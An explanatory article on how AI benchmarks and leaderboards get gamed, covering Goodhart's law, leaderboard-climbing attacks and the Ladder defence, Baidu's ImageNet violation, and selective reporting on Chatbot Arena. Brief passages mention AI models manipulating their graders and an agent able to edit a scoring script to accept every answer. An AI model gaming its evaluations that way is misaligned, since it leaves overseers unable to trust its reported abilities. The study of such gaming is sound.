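# Gaming of AI benchmarks and competitions: how tests become targets, and whether contests narrow research

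## What are AI benchmarks and competitions, and why does rewarding a score distort it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks may involve labelling photographs, answering exam questions or fixing faulty programs. A competition uses the same setup, but has an organiser who sets rules and a deadline and usually offers a prize. Both tend to produce a leaderboard, a public ranking of models or teams by score.

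In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarks that complaining about benchmarks is a tradition in the field. Critics say that competitors find ways to raise their scores without improving their models, and that fixed tests keep researchers to narrow aims and crowd out more creative work. Hardt accepts these criticisms, but he also regards competing for leaderboard positions as the main way machine learning has advanced.

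### The basic recipe

Machine learning programs learn from examples, and a program that memorised its examples would answer all of them correctly but be useless on anything new. To test programs on new examples, a competition's organiser collects examples with known answers and splits them into a training set and a test set. Competitors receive the training set with its answers and may use it however they like. The organiser withholds the answers to the test set, which makes it a holdout set, and uses them only to score entries. The organiser then publishes a ranking of the entrants. Many benchmark organisers publish the test answers too, trusting developers not to train on them.

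MNIST, a small benchmark, illustrates what a score means. It contains 70,000 images of single handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose a program identifies 9,900 of the test digits correctly, a score of 99 per cent. The standard error of that score is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. If the test images are a random draw from a larger pool, and the developer settled on the program before seeing any test results, the program's accuracy on the whole pool is very probably within 0.2 percentage points of 99 per cent.

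Both conditions matter, and so does the pool the examples come from. The MNIST digits are small, centred, grey on black, and written by Americans. A postal service in Europe, where many people put a bar through the 7, wants a program that reads smudged numbers on parcels. It cares about a latent capability, the general ability that the score is supposed to reflect and that nobody can observe directly. The 99 per cent precisely measures a related but narrower ability, which is reading digits like those in MNIST.

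### Who rewards a high score

Customers and investors look at scores when choosing between models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that chief executives now quote benchmark results to their shareholders, such as scores on MMLU, a college-level multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. He also recalls how news of an underdog's win on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world. Researchers are rewarded with publication. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best earlier result as the rule for justifying a new method. Scores also affect funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor showing on a speech benchmark run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 1987 helped dry up money for AI research. A prize fund makes the link between results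 and rewards explicit by offering an inducement prize, a reward announced in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal.

A score can be treated as the sum of ability and whatever helps only on that particular test. A developer with a month to spare can work on either. A buyer who could see ability directly would pay only for ability, but a buyer who sees only the total pays as much for a point of test-specific work as for a point of ability. The developer therefore has reason to pursue whichever point takes less work. This incentive is the same whether the money comes from a prize or a customer's contract. Benchmark gaming is any action that raises a score or rank without a matching gain in the ability the test is meant to measure, and it need not break a rule.

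A competition organiser can inspect the winning entry and disqualify it. Benchmark results for commercial models mostly face no such check, because comparison between these models has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, as Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. The developer chooses which benchmarks to show there.

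### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the general problem began as a joke about money. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money the British public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971. Within a couple of years it had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held for narrow money. Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* attributes much of this breakdown to the policy change itself. Banks now competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Other developed countries had a similar experience in those years, and the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator almost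 always failed worst.

Goodhart presented the observation at a conference in Sydney in 1975, in a paper he later reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote what is now called Goodhart's law, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In a later note that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He also wrote there that an authority that has set a target wants to be able to claim success, and so may ignore manipulation it notices.

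The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the same decade, based on his study of how governments evaluate social programmes. He held that the more weight a number carries in social decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more its use damages the activity it was meant to track. His clearest example was a school experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and argued in their defence that the agreed goal was only a higher score on that test. Most observers found this scandalous, but they still disagreed about whether a contractor should be allowed to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests, a dispute much like the one AI developers are having fifty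 years later.

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's claim is about a statistical relationship, and he qualified it with "tend to". Campbell's is about people under pressure, and it includes a second harm, since the teaching in Texarkana got worse along with the test. Strathern's version is the broadest and least qualified. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a measure can lose some accuracy when it becomes a target and still be worth having. The blogger alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, repeats a remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart usually mean Campbell, which is often true when they are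 discussing AI benchmarks.

### Four ways the link breaks

These sayings don't explain how a measure fails, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and examine what happens to the relation between them when someone selects or acts on the basis of M.

In the **regressional** form, the metric equals the goal plus noise, M = G + error, so choosing the highest M selects for luck as well as ability. Suppose entrants' true accuracy averages 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test has 1,000 questions, which adds a chance error with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. One entrant scores 85. If ability and error are both normally distributed, only 2² / (2² + 1.3²) of the entrant's 5-point lead over the average, roughly 70 per cent, is likely to be real,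 and the best estimate of their true accuracy is about 83.5. Every inexact metric has this effect, but it is mild. The top scorer is still the best choice, and anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the error to drafting basketball players on height alone and rates it the easiest of the four forms to overcome.

But how mild the effect is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge abilities, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A leaked answer key would produce errors of this kind, because the few entrants who had it would fill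 the top places whatever their ability.

In the **extremal** form of Goodhart's law, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 3 questions in every 100, a model that is always right scores 97%. Higher scores generally mean more correct answers up to that point, but a model can only score above it by agreeing with some of the key's mistakes. Similarly, an exam that ranks human candidates well may rank programs badly if they score higher than any human did, because the exam was never checked in that range.

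**Causal** distortion occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader trained on human ratings may learn to favour length. A developer who then optimises for that grader's score gets longer answers that are no better.

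**Adversarial.** In adversarial cases, another party responds to the metric in pursuit of its own goals. The first three mechanisms can occur without anyone having bad intentions. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects" here, named after the story (possibly a legend) that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a competition offers a prize for the top score on questions taken from public websites, an entrant can find the pages and train on them. The other party can also be the model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their graders on purpose but warned that later models might be able to, and later models have since done so.

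### Four routes to a misleading score

Those mechanisms are different ways that a metric can fail to reflect a goal. Sorting cases by what the competitor does is also useful, and the digit test can illustrate each type.

A competitor who can submit repeatedly can learn a little about the hidden answers from each score. If she changes her answer for one image, resubmits the file and sees the score rise by one ten-thousandth, she knows the new answer is right. The result is adaptive overfitting, in which a model is fitted to the quirks of the holdout set.

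She can instead build twenty versions, test them all in private and publish only the best score, which is called selective reporting. Each of the twenty scores is genuine, and no version has learned anything from the test. The published score still misleads readers, because they take the luckiest result for a typical one.

People often confuse two kinds of training for the test. Contamination means that test questions or answers are in the training data, which can happen unintentionally when models learn from large parts of the internet. Training on the test task means using material that resembles the benchmark's questions and format without including the questions themselves, such as thousands of extra digits in the same American handwriting. Some of the gain is real, because the program does get better at reading such digits, but little of it helps the postal service in Europe.

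Finally, she can interfere with the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. If she edits the scoring script to accept everything, the score no longer depends on the answers. With a digit reader, this takes a dishonest human, but an agent (an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line) may be able to reach the script by itself.

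The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A fresh set of questions of the same kind will expose repeated submission, selective reporting and memorised answers, since none of these helps with unseen questions. But training on the test task will go undetected because its benefits carry over to the new questions, and fresh questions do not help against a corrupted grader.

### Hardt's puzzle

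Benchmarks have worked better than their many ways of failing would suggest. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test set locked away. Instead, they put it on the internet, where popular benchmarks draw millions of downloads and evaluations from people who tune their models to get slightly better scores. Yet ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supported real improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade under fierce competition. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers.

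Part of Hardt's answer is that models' accuracy changes from one dataset to another, but their ranking stays largely the same. A ranking can be right even when every score is inflated, as long as the inflation is about the same for every model.

Developers train large language models on huge scrapes of the web, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a test, or of similar material, each model has seen. A weaker model may therefore rank above a better one because it saw more of this material in training. Newer benchmarks often average many tasks into one table, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark of this type can change the order of the leaders, a problem familiar from voting theory. Models used as graders favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct this bias with a sample of human judgements, but Hardt reports that once the model under test is as good as its judge, even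 the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

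## Does repeated testing against the same hidden answers wear a test out?

Competitors usually submit an entry, look at the score, change something and submit again. Enough rounds of this can cause adaptive overfitting. In theory the damage can be large, but researchers who looked for adaptive overfitting in real competitions found little.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

In 2015 Hardt described a way to climb a leaderboard without looking at the data. He called it "wacky boosting", after boosting, a standard technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one. Suppose the organiser holds n hidden labels, each either 0 or 1. The competitor then takes three steps:

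1. Submit k lists of random 0s and 1s.
2. Keep every list that scores above 50 per cent.
3. For each label, take a majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets half the labels right on average, but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of hidden labels. For n = 4,000 that is 0.79 percentage points. About half the lists score above 50 per cent, and those lists exceed 50 per cent by an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The kept lists are therefore right on about 50.6 per cent of the hidden labels on average.

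The vote amplifies this small edge. With k = 700, the competitor keeps about 350 lists. On any one label, an average of 177.2 of them are correct, which is 2.2 more than half. The standard deviation is √350/2, or about 9.4, so the average is 0.24 standard deviations above a tie. Under a normal approximation, the majority is right 59 per cent of the time, which is the competitor's public score. On fresh data the same entry scores 50 per cent, because the selection carried no information about labels outside the hidden set.

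In symbols, the same steps give a margin of √(k/(πn)) standard deviations. While the gain is small, it is about 0.22 × √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it. By comparison, a competitor who kept the best of the 700 random lists would score only about 52.5 per cent.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) prove that the gain is of order √(k/n) and apply the attack to the scoring system of Kaggle, the best-known platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits its hidden labels into a public part, which it uses to score submissions during the contest, and a private part, which it uses to decide the winner at the end. It also limits how often people may submit and rounds scores to about five decimal places. The rounding doesn't prevent the attack, which works even if each score is off by up to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. The competitor also doesn't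 need to know which labels are public.

Hardt also simulated the attack on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a prize pool of $3 million. The answers there were positive numbers, so he started with two candidate entries and made new ones by taking each prediction at random from one or the other. He kept the mixtures that beat the average score of the two originals and combined them by majority vote. Within 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one real team had made, the error fell from 0.462 to 0.452, enough to move an entrant from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard. Hardt did not have the hidden answers, so he modelled them from information that Kaggle had released, and he warned readers not to treat the numbers as definitive. The higher rank would not have won any money, since the prize depended on the private labels.

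### The Ladder

A private set protects the prize but not the public leaderboard, which competitors watch for months. Blum and Hardt's Ladder addresses this by releasing less information. The organiser picks a step size η, such as half a percentage point, and records the competitor's lowest error rate so far. If a new submission beats that record by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the previous rate again, and the competitor learns only that the entry was not clearly better.

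This deprives wacky boosting of most of the scores it relies on. A random list produces a new score only if it beats every earlier list, so only about log k of the k lists do.

The proof works by counting what a competitor could learn. Error rates lie between 0 and 1 and each update lowers the record by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η updates. Everything the competitor has learned is contained in a list of when the updates happened and what they showed, which takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. The entries that a competitor might submit in response therefore form a limited family, and standard statistics bound the largest sampling error in that family at about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The step size adds an error of η. A smaller η gives finer scores but leaks more information. The two errors balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and the total error is of the same order.

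The error bound now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, whereas Kaggle's error can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also show that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n). Their own guarantee is loose for small tests. With 4,000 labels and 700 submissions, it allows an error of more than 20 percentage points.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They used a version that sets its own step size by requiring a new entry to beat the old one by one standard error of the difference. Under wacky boosting, its error stayed within what chance alone would produce in the best of k random lists. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The ranking nearly matched Kaggle's, with a few changes of position in the top ten, so an organiser would lose little by adopting this version.

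The Ladder also has weaknesses. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found an attack that badly biases it, and proposed adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores. The noise also improves the error bound from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, ignoring logarithms. An organiser who runs the Ladder separately for each team must also trust that nobody has a second account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a competitor has 30 accounts, the test set must be 30 times as large.

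### Baidu's 30 accounts

A team at the Chinese search company Baidu used at least that many accounts on the test server of the ImageNet challenge, the annual contest built on the ImageNet photographs. The server allowed two submissions a week, which would have come to about 48 between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. ImageNet's organisers (2015) counted at least 200 from the team in that period, including more than 40 in five days in March.

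Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent on 11 May, below Google's 4.8 and Microsoft's 4.94. The challenge counted an answer as wrong only if the correct label was missing from a model's five guesses. The organisers explained that extra submissions could help a team pick the luckiest of many similar versions of its model and use the test results to decide what to work on next.

The benefit of picking the luckiest version is easy to estimate. The test had 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.6 per cent has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good and unrelated entries would look about 0.18 points better than it was, and Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22. Baidu's versions were presumably closely related and would have been lucky or unlucky on mostly the same images, so the benefit was probably smaller than that. Nobody can similarly estimate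 the benefit of using the test to guide months of research, but the scores were close enough that even a small advantage mattered.

The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it to stay away from the server and the challenge for 12 months. The team apologised for "this mistake". After an internal inquiry, Baidu announced that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit and that it had dismissed him. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* named him as Ren Wu, the lead author of the paper reporting the result. Wu denied cheating and argued in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) that the limit applied to each person, so his paper's five authors could have made around 260 submissions. He admitted only that the team had twice submitted more than ten times in a week.

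### What ordinary competitors do to a test

Few teams break the rules this way. Kaggle's records show what happens when thousands of people mostly follow them. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scored every submission on both public and private labels, but competitors saw only the public score until the contest closed. Most contests split the labels at random, so a public score well above the private one would be a sign of adaptive overfitting.

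They looked most closely at 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of them, private accuracy rose along with public accuracy. In the other, the organisers had not split the data at random. The busiest contest drew 35,247 submissions, scored against about 249,000 public labels. If the labels had been yes/no and a single attacker had made all the submissions, wacky boosting would have gained about 8 points. In the contest itself, public and private accuracy matched closely, even among the top tenth of entries.

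Some other contests showed traces of overfitting. The top entries to an insurance company's contest had public scores about 1 point too high. The gaps in many contests were also larger than a random split should produce, although with so many labels, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant. The largest gaps came from contests with poor test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 from the brain recordings of only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

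Kaggle's entrants have a reason not to chase the public score, since doing so may make them lose on the private one. Researchers who used ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tuned their models on the same test images for almost a decade without that deterrent, because they faced no final test on new images.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for both benchmarks by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the original source, choosing ones uploaded around the same time as the old ones. They hired online workers to check the labels, as ImageNet's creators had done.

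Counting only a model's first guess, every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The top ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 per cent to 72.2.

This looks like a worn-out test. But if tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. In fact they tended to lose less. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, lost 12.5 points, while the top model lost 10.7. Across all the ImageNet models, the results fit a straight line:

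new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test therefore corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points. The order of the models hardly changed. The ImageNet model that ranked first on the old test ranked third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth moved to first, but their new scores were the same to one decimal place. AlexNet stayed 64th.

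Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder photographs. They recorded what share of workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class, and built further test sets using different levels of agreement. When average agreement was 93 per cent, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. At 73 per cent, they scored almost 12 points lower. The photographs in both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, so a detail of data cleaning changed the scores by about 14 points. The experiment cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same number of points.

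A simple statistical model helps explain why scores can move so much while rankings stay the same. Each AI model has a skill s, each photograph has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. Harder photographs raise μ, which lowers every score but does not change the ranking. The top model's 82.9 per cent corresponds to a position of 0.95 on the curve, and AlexNet's 56.5 per cent to 0.16. Subtracting 0.34 from both predicts new scores of 73 and 43 per cent, and the measured ones were 72 and 44. Recht and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of the pattern, without insisting that it is the true one.

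### How far the rankings travel

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a much bigger change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but otherwise as different from it as possible. They excluded ImageNet's classes, took the images from a huge crawl of the web and used a program to label them by matching captions, with no human checking. Then they trained nine well-known architectures (network designs) from scratch on the new images, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracies ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 on ImageNet, but the nine architectures ranked in the same order. Each design's relative improvement over its predecessors was also about the same.

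This is good evidence that years of work on ImageNet produced improvements that carry over to other pictures. It is weaker evidence about close contests, because each of the nine designs marked a notable shift, and large differences are easier to reproduce than the fractions of a point that separated Baidu from Google.

The rankings were less useful on practical tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, adapted 19 ImageNet models to six tasks, including grading eye disease and identifying animals in wildlife cameras. Among models scoring above 70 per cent on ImageNet, each further point of ImageNet accuracy brought 0.11 points on the wildlife photographs, 0.29 on images of proteins in cells, and 0.05 or less on the other four tasks. Better results on eye disease were possible, since the winners of a Kaggle contest on the same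 problem had done better with extra data and other changes to training. Earlier studies had found that ImageNet progress carried over well, but mostly to other collections of photographs from the web.

ImageNet did eventually lose some of its value for comparing the best models, partly because of faulty labels, a problem that hiding the answers does not prevent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about a fifth of its images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against corrected labels and found that the original score tracked the corrected one closely for weaker models and less closely for stronger ones. Several models were already more accurate than the original labels.

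### Why practice was kinder than theory

Wacky boosting is a method for competitors whose only aim is to extract the answers. Most competitors try to build a better model instead, which is an easier way to raise the score on a large test. Their habits also protect the test. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

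*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy would imply, and proved that such agreement makes a test set last longer. If two models are each right on 75 per cent of images and their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 37.5 per cent of the images. If that happens on only 10 per cent, the random error in the gap between their scores is about half as large, because most of their luck is shared and cancels in the comparison. This is another reason for rankings to be steadier than scores.

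ImageNet's 1,000 classes also helped, because a score reveals less about each hidden label when there are many possible labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) shows that with m classes, k submissions and n test images, the most any attack can gain falls from the order of √(k/n) to the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring logarithms. For 200 submissions against 100,000 images in 1,000 classes, and ignoring constants too, the limit falls from 4.5 percentage points to 0.2.

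### Language models

None of these replications involved a large language model, and several of the protections look weaker for those models. A multiple-choice exam with four options has m = 4, which only halves the √(k/n) term. Small tests are also more vulnerable. On 500 yes/no questions, wacky boosting would gain 10 points with 100 submissions.

The larger worry is about rankings. ImageNet competitors typically trained on the same fixed set of images, which helps explain why their models made similar mistakes and why a harder test hurt them all alike. Language model developers choose their own training data, so changing the questions may hurt one model much more than another. Salaudeen and Hardt could remove this problem by retraining every design on identical data, but outsiders cannot do that with a commercial model. Hardt also notes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent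 Systems that rankings that average many tasks become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied. He concludes that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to these benchmarks.

Submission limits and the Ladder also work only if every test run goes through the organiser's server. When the answers are public, developers can run the test privately as often as they like, and outsiders don't know how many attempts came before the published score.

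## How much does publishing only the best of many private attempts inflate a ranking?

In selective reporting, a developer tests several versions of a model privately and publishes only the best result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena, formerly LMArena.

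### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The questions keep changing and have no answer key, so contestants can't extract hidden answers as they could on Kaggle.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Instead, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their games. It gives each AI model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

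P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. The published rating is a logarithm of the strength, scaled as in chess so that a model with a 400-point lead wins ten times as often as it loses. A 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the votes, and a 10-point lead 51.4 per cent.

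Each rating also contains chance error. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. After n votes, the win rate has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 350/√n points, ignoring ties. That is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 on the Arena, enough for second place. The post credited that rating to "an experimental chat version", which differed from the model developers could download.

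After users complained, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reposted, the Arena wrote that Meta had not interpreted the Arena's policy as expected, and should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena then tested the version Meta had released, which stood in 32nd place on 12 April.

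The Decoder noted that many scores on the board were very close, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Arena's "style control" adjusts ratings statistically for features such as length and formatting, but it moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so most of that version's appeal to voters lay in something the adjustment did not capture.

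Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation. But LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out, so his remark is weaker evidence than a confession from the team would be. Still, Meta's launch post had already disclosed that the Arena score belonged to a separate version.

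### Luck and real appeal

Maverick's second place could have come from a lucky score, from a version that voters really preferred, or from both. The part due to luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, each with an independent, normally distributed error. The highest error will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above zero for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. In rating points, the expected excess is:

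| Private variants | 1,200 votes each (noise of 10 points) | 3,000 votes each (noise of 6.3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few private variants. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, going from 10 variants to 50 adds only about 7 points to the best score. Picking the highest score partly selects for luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Re-scoring the winner on a new round of votes removes this inflation.

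Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22. The best of 27 should then score about 45 points above the family's average. About 36 points of that lead are real, because true differences account for 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80 per cent, of the variance. The other 9 points would disappear if the variant were rated again on new votes.

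Those 36 points are a fair measure of what Arena voters like. But if readers take the rating as a measure of general ability, the points are inflation to the extent that the variants differ in how appealing their answers are rather than in competence.

### The evidence of private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by employees of Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected contests from the site and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google. They found no private variants from academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 if the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images is included. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it.

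Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta had gained. Instead, they simulated the effect using a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their list of findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 variants in their description of the simulation.

The two figures imply very different spreads among the variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27. Chance accounts for a standard deviation of only about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so in both cases nearly all of the simulated gain comes from assuming that some variants really are much more popular than others.

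The researchers also ran experiments on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than the average gap between two identical models. A developer would gain about 6 points by publishing the better of two such scores. The larger model's 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in appeal.

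In both experiments, each place in the ranking corresponded to about 4 points. If scores at the top of the board were similarly close, 20 points of luck would raise a model about five places. The released Maverick ranked 30 places below the experimental one, so most of that gap must have come from the tuning.

### The Arena's reply

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated 100 points had nothing to do with its site. It argued that the simulation drew random numbers around 1200 and that their spread, which determined the result, was an arbitrary choice. LMArena's own simulation used real Arena data and identical variants. After 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, the winner's rating was about 11 points too high. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, which doesn't account for ties reducing the noise.

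The company's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants. It argues that luck disappears as new votes arrive, and that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job". In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company called it a "positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

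The Arena's figure of 11 points for the effect of luck is well supported, and luck cannot explain the paper's figure of 100 at the number of votes the site collects. But new votes reduce the excess only gradually. If the site keeps the votes from the test phase, an 11-point excess based on 3,000 votes is still 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes, and falls to 1 point only after 30,000 more. In early 2025 the Arena announced a pre-tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. A launch-day score could therefore be based entirely on the votes that the developer had used to pick the winner. For the best of 27 equally good variants, that score would be about 15 points too high on the day it attracted the most attention.

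The defence that this is just choosing the best model is less convincing, because it equates the best model with the variant voters like best. Maverick's experimental version won votes that the released model did not. Fresh votes would not have corrected that, since voters did prefer the experimental version.

### Who could test, and who got the data

The two sides also disputed whether large companies had received special treatment. Singh and colleagues described an "unstated policy" that let a few preferred companies test many variants and withdraw those that did poorly. LMArena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said large labs submitted more because they built more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, including vision models,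 two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But LMArena promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules had left this unclear.

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that serves its own model on the Arena sees every question users ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI also appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 per cent for one from the start-up Reka. The Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

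LMArena disputed the paper's figure of roughly 9 per cent for open-source models and put the figure for open models at 40.9 per cent. The paper's 9 per cent covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7 per cent for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

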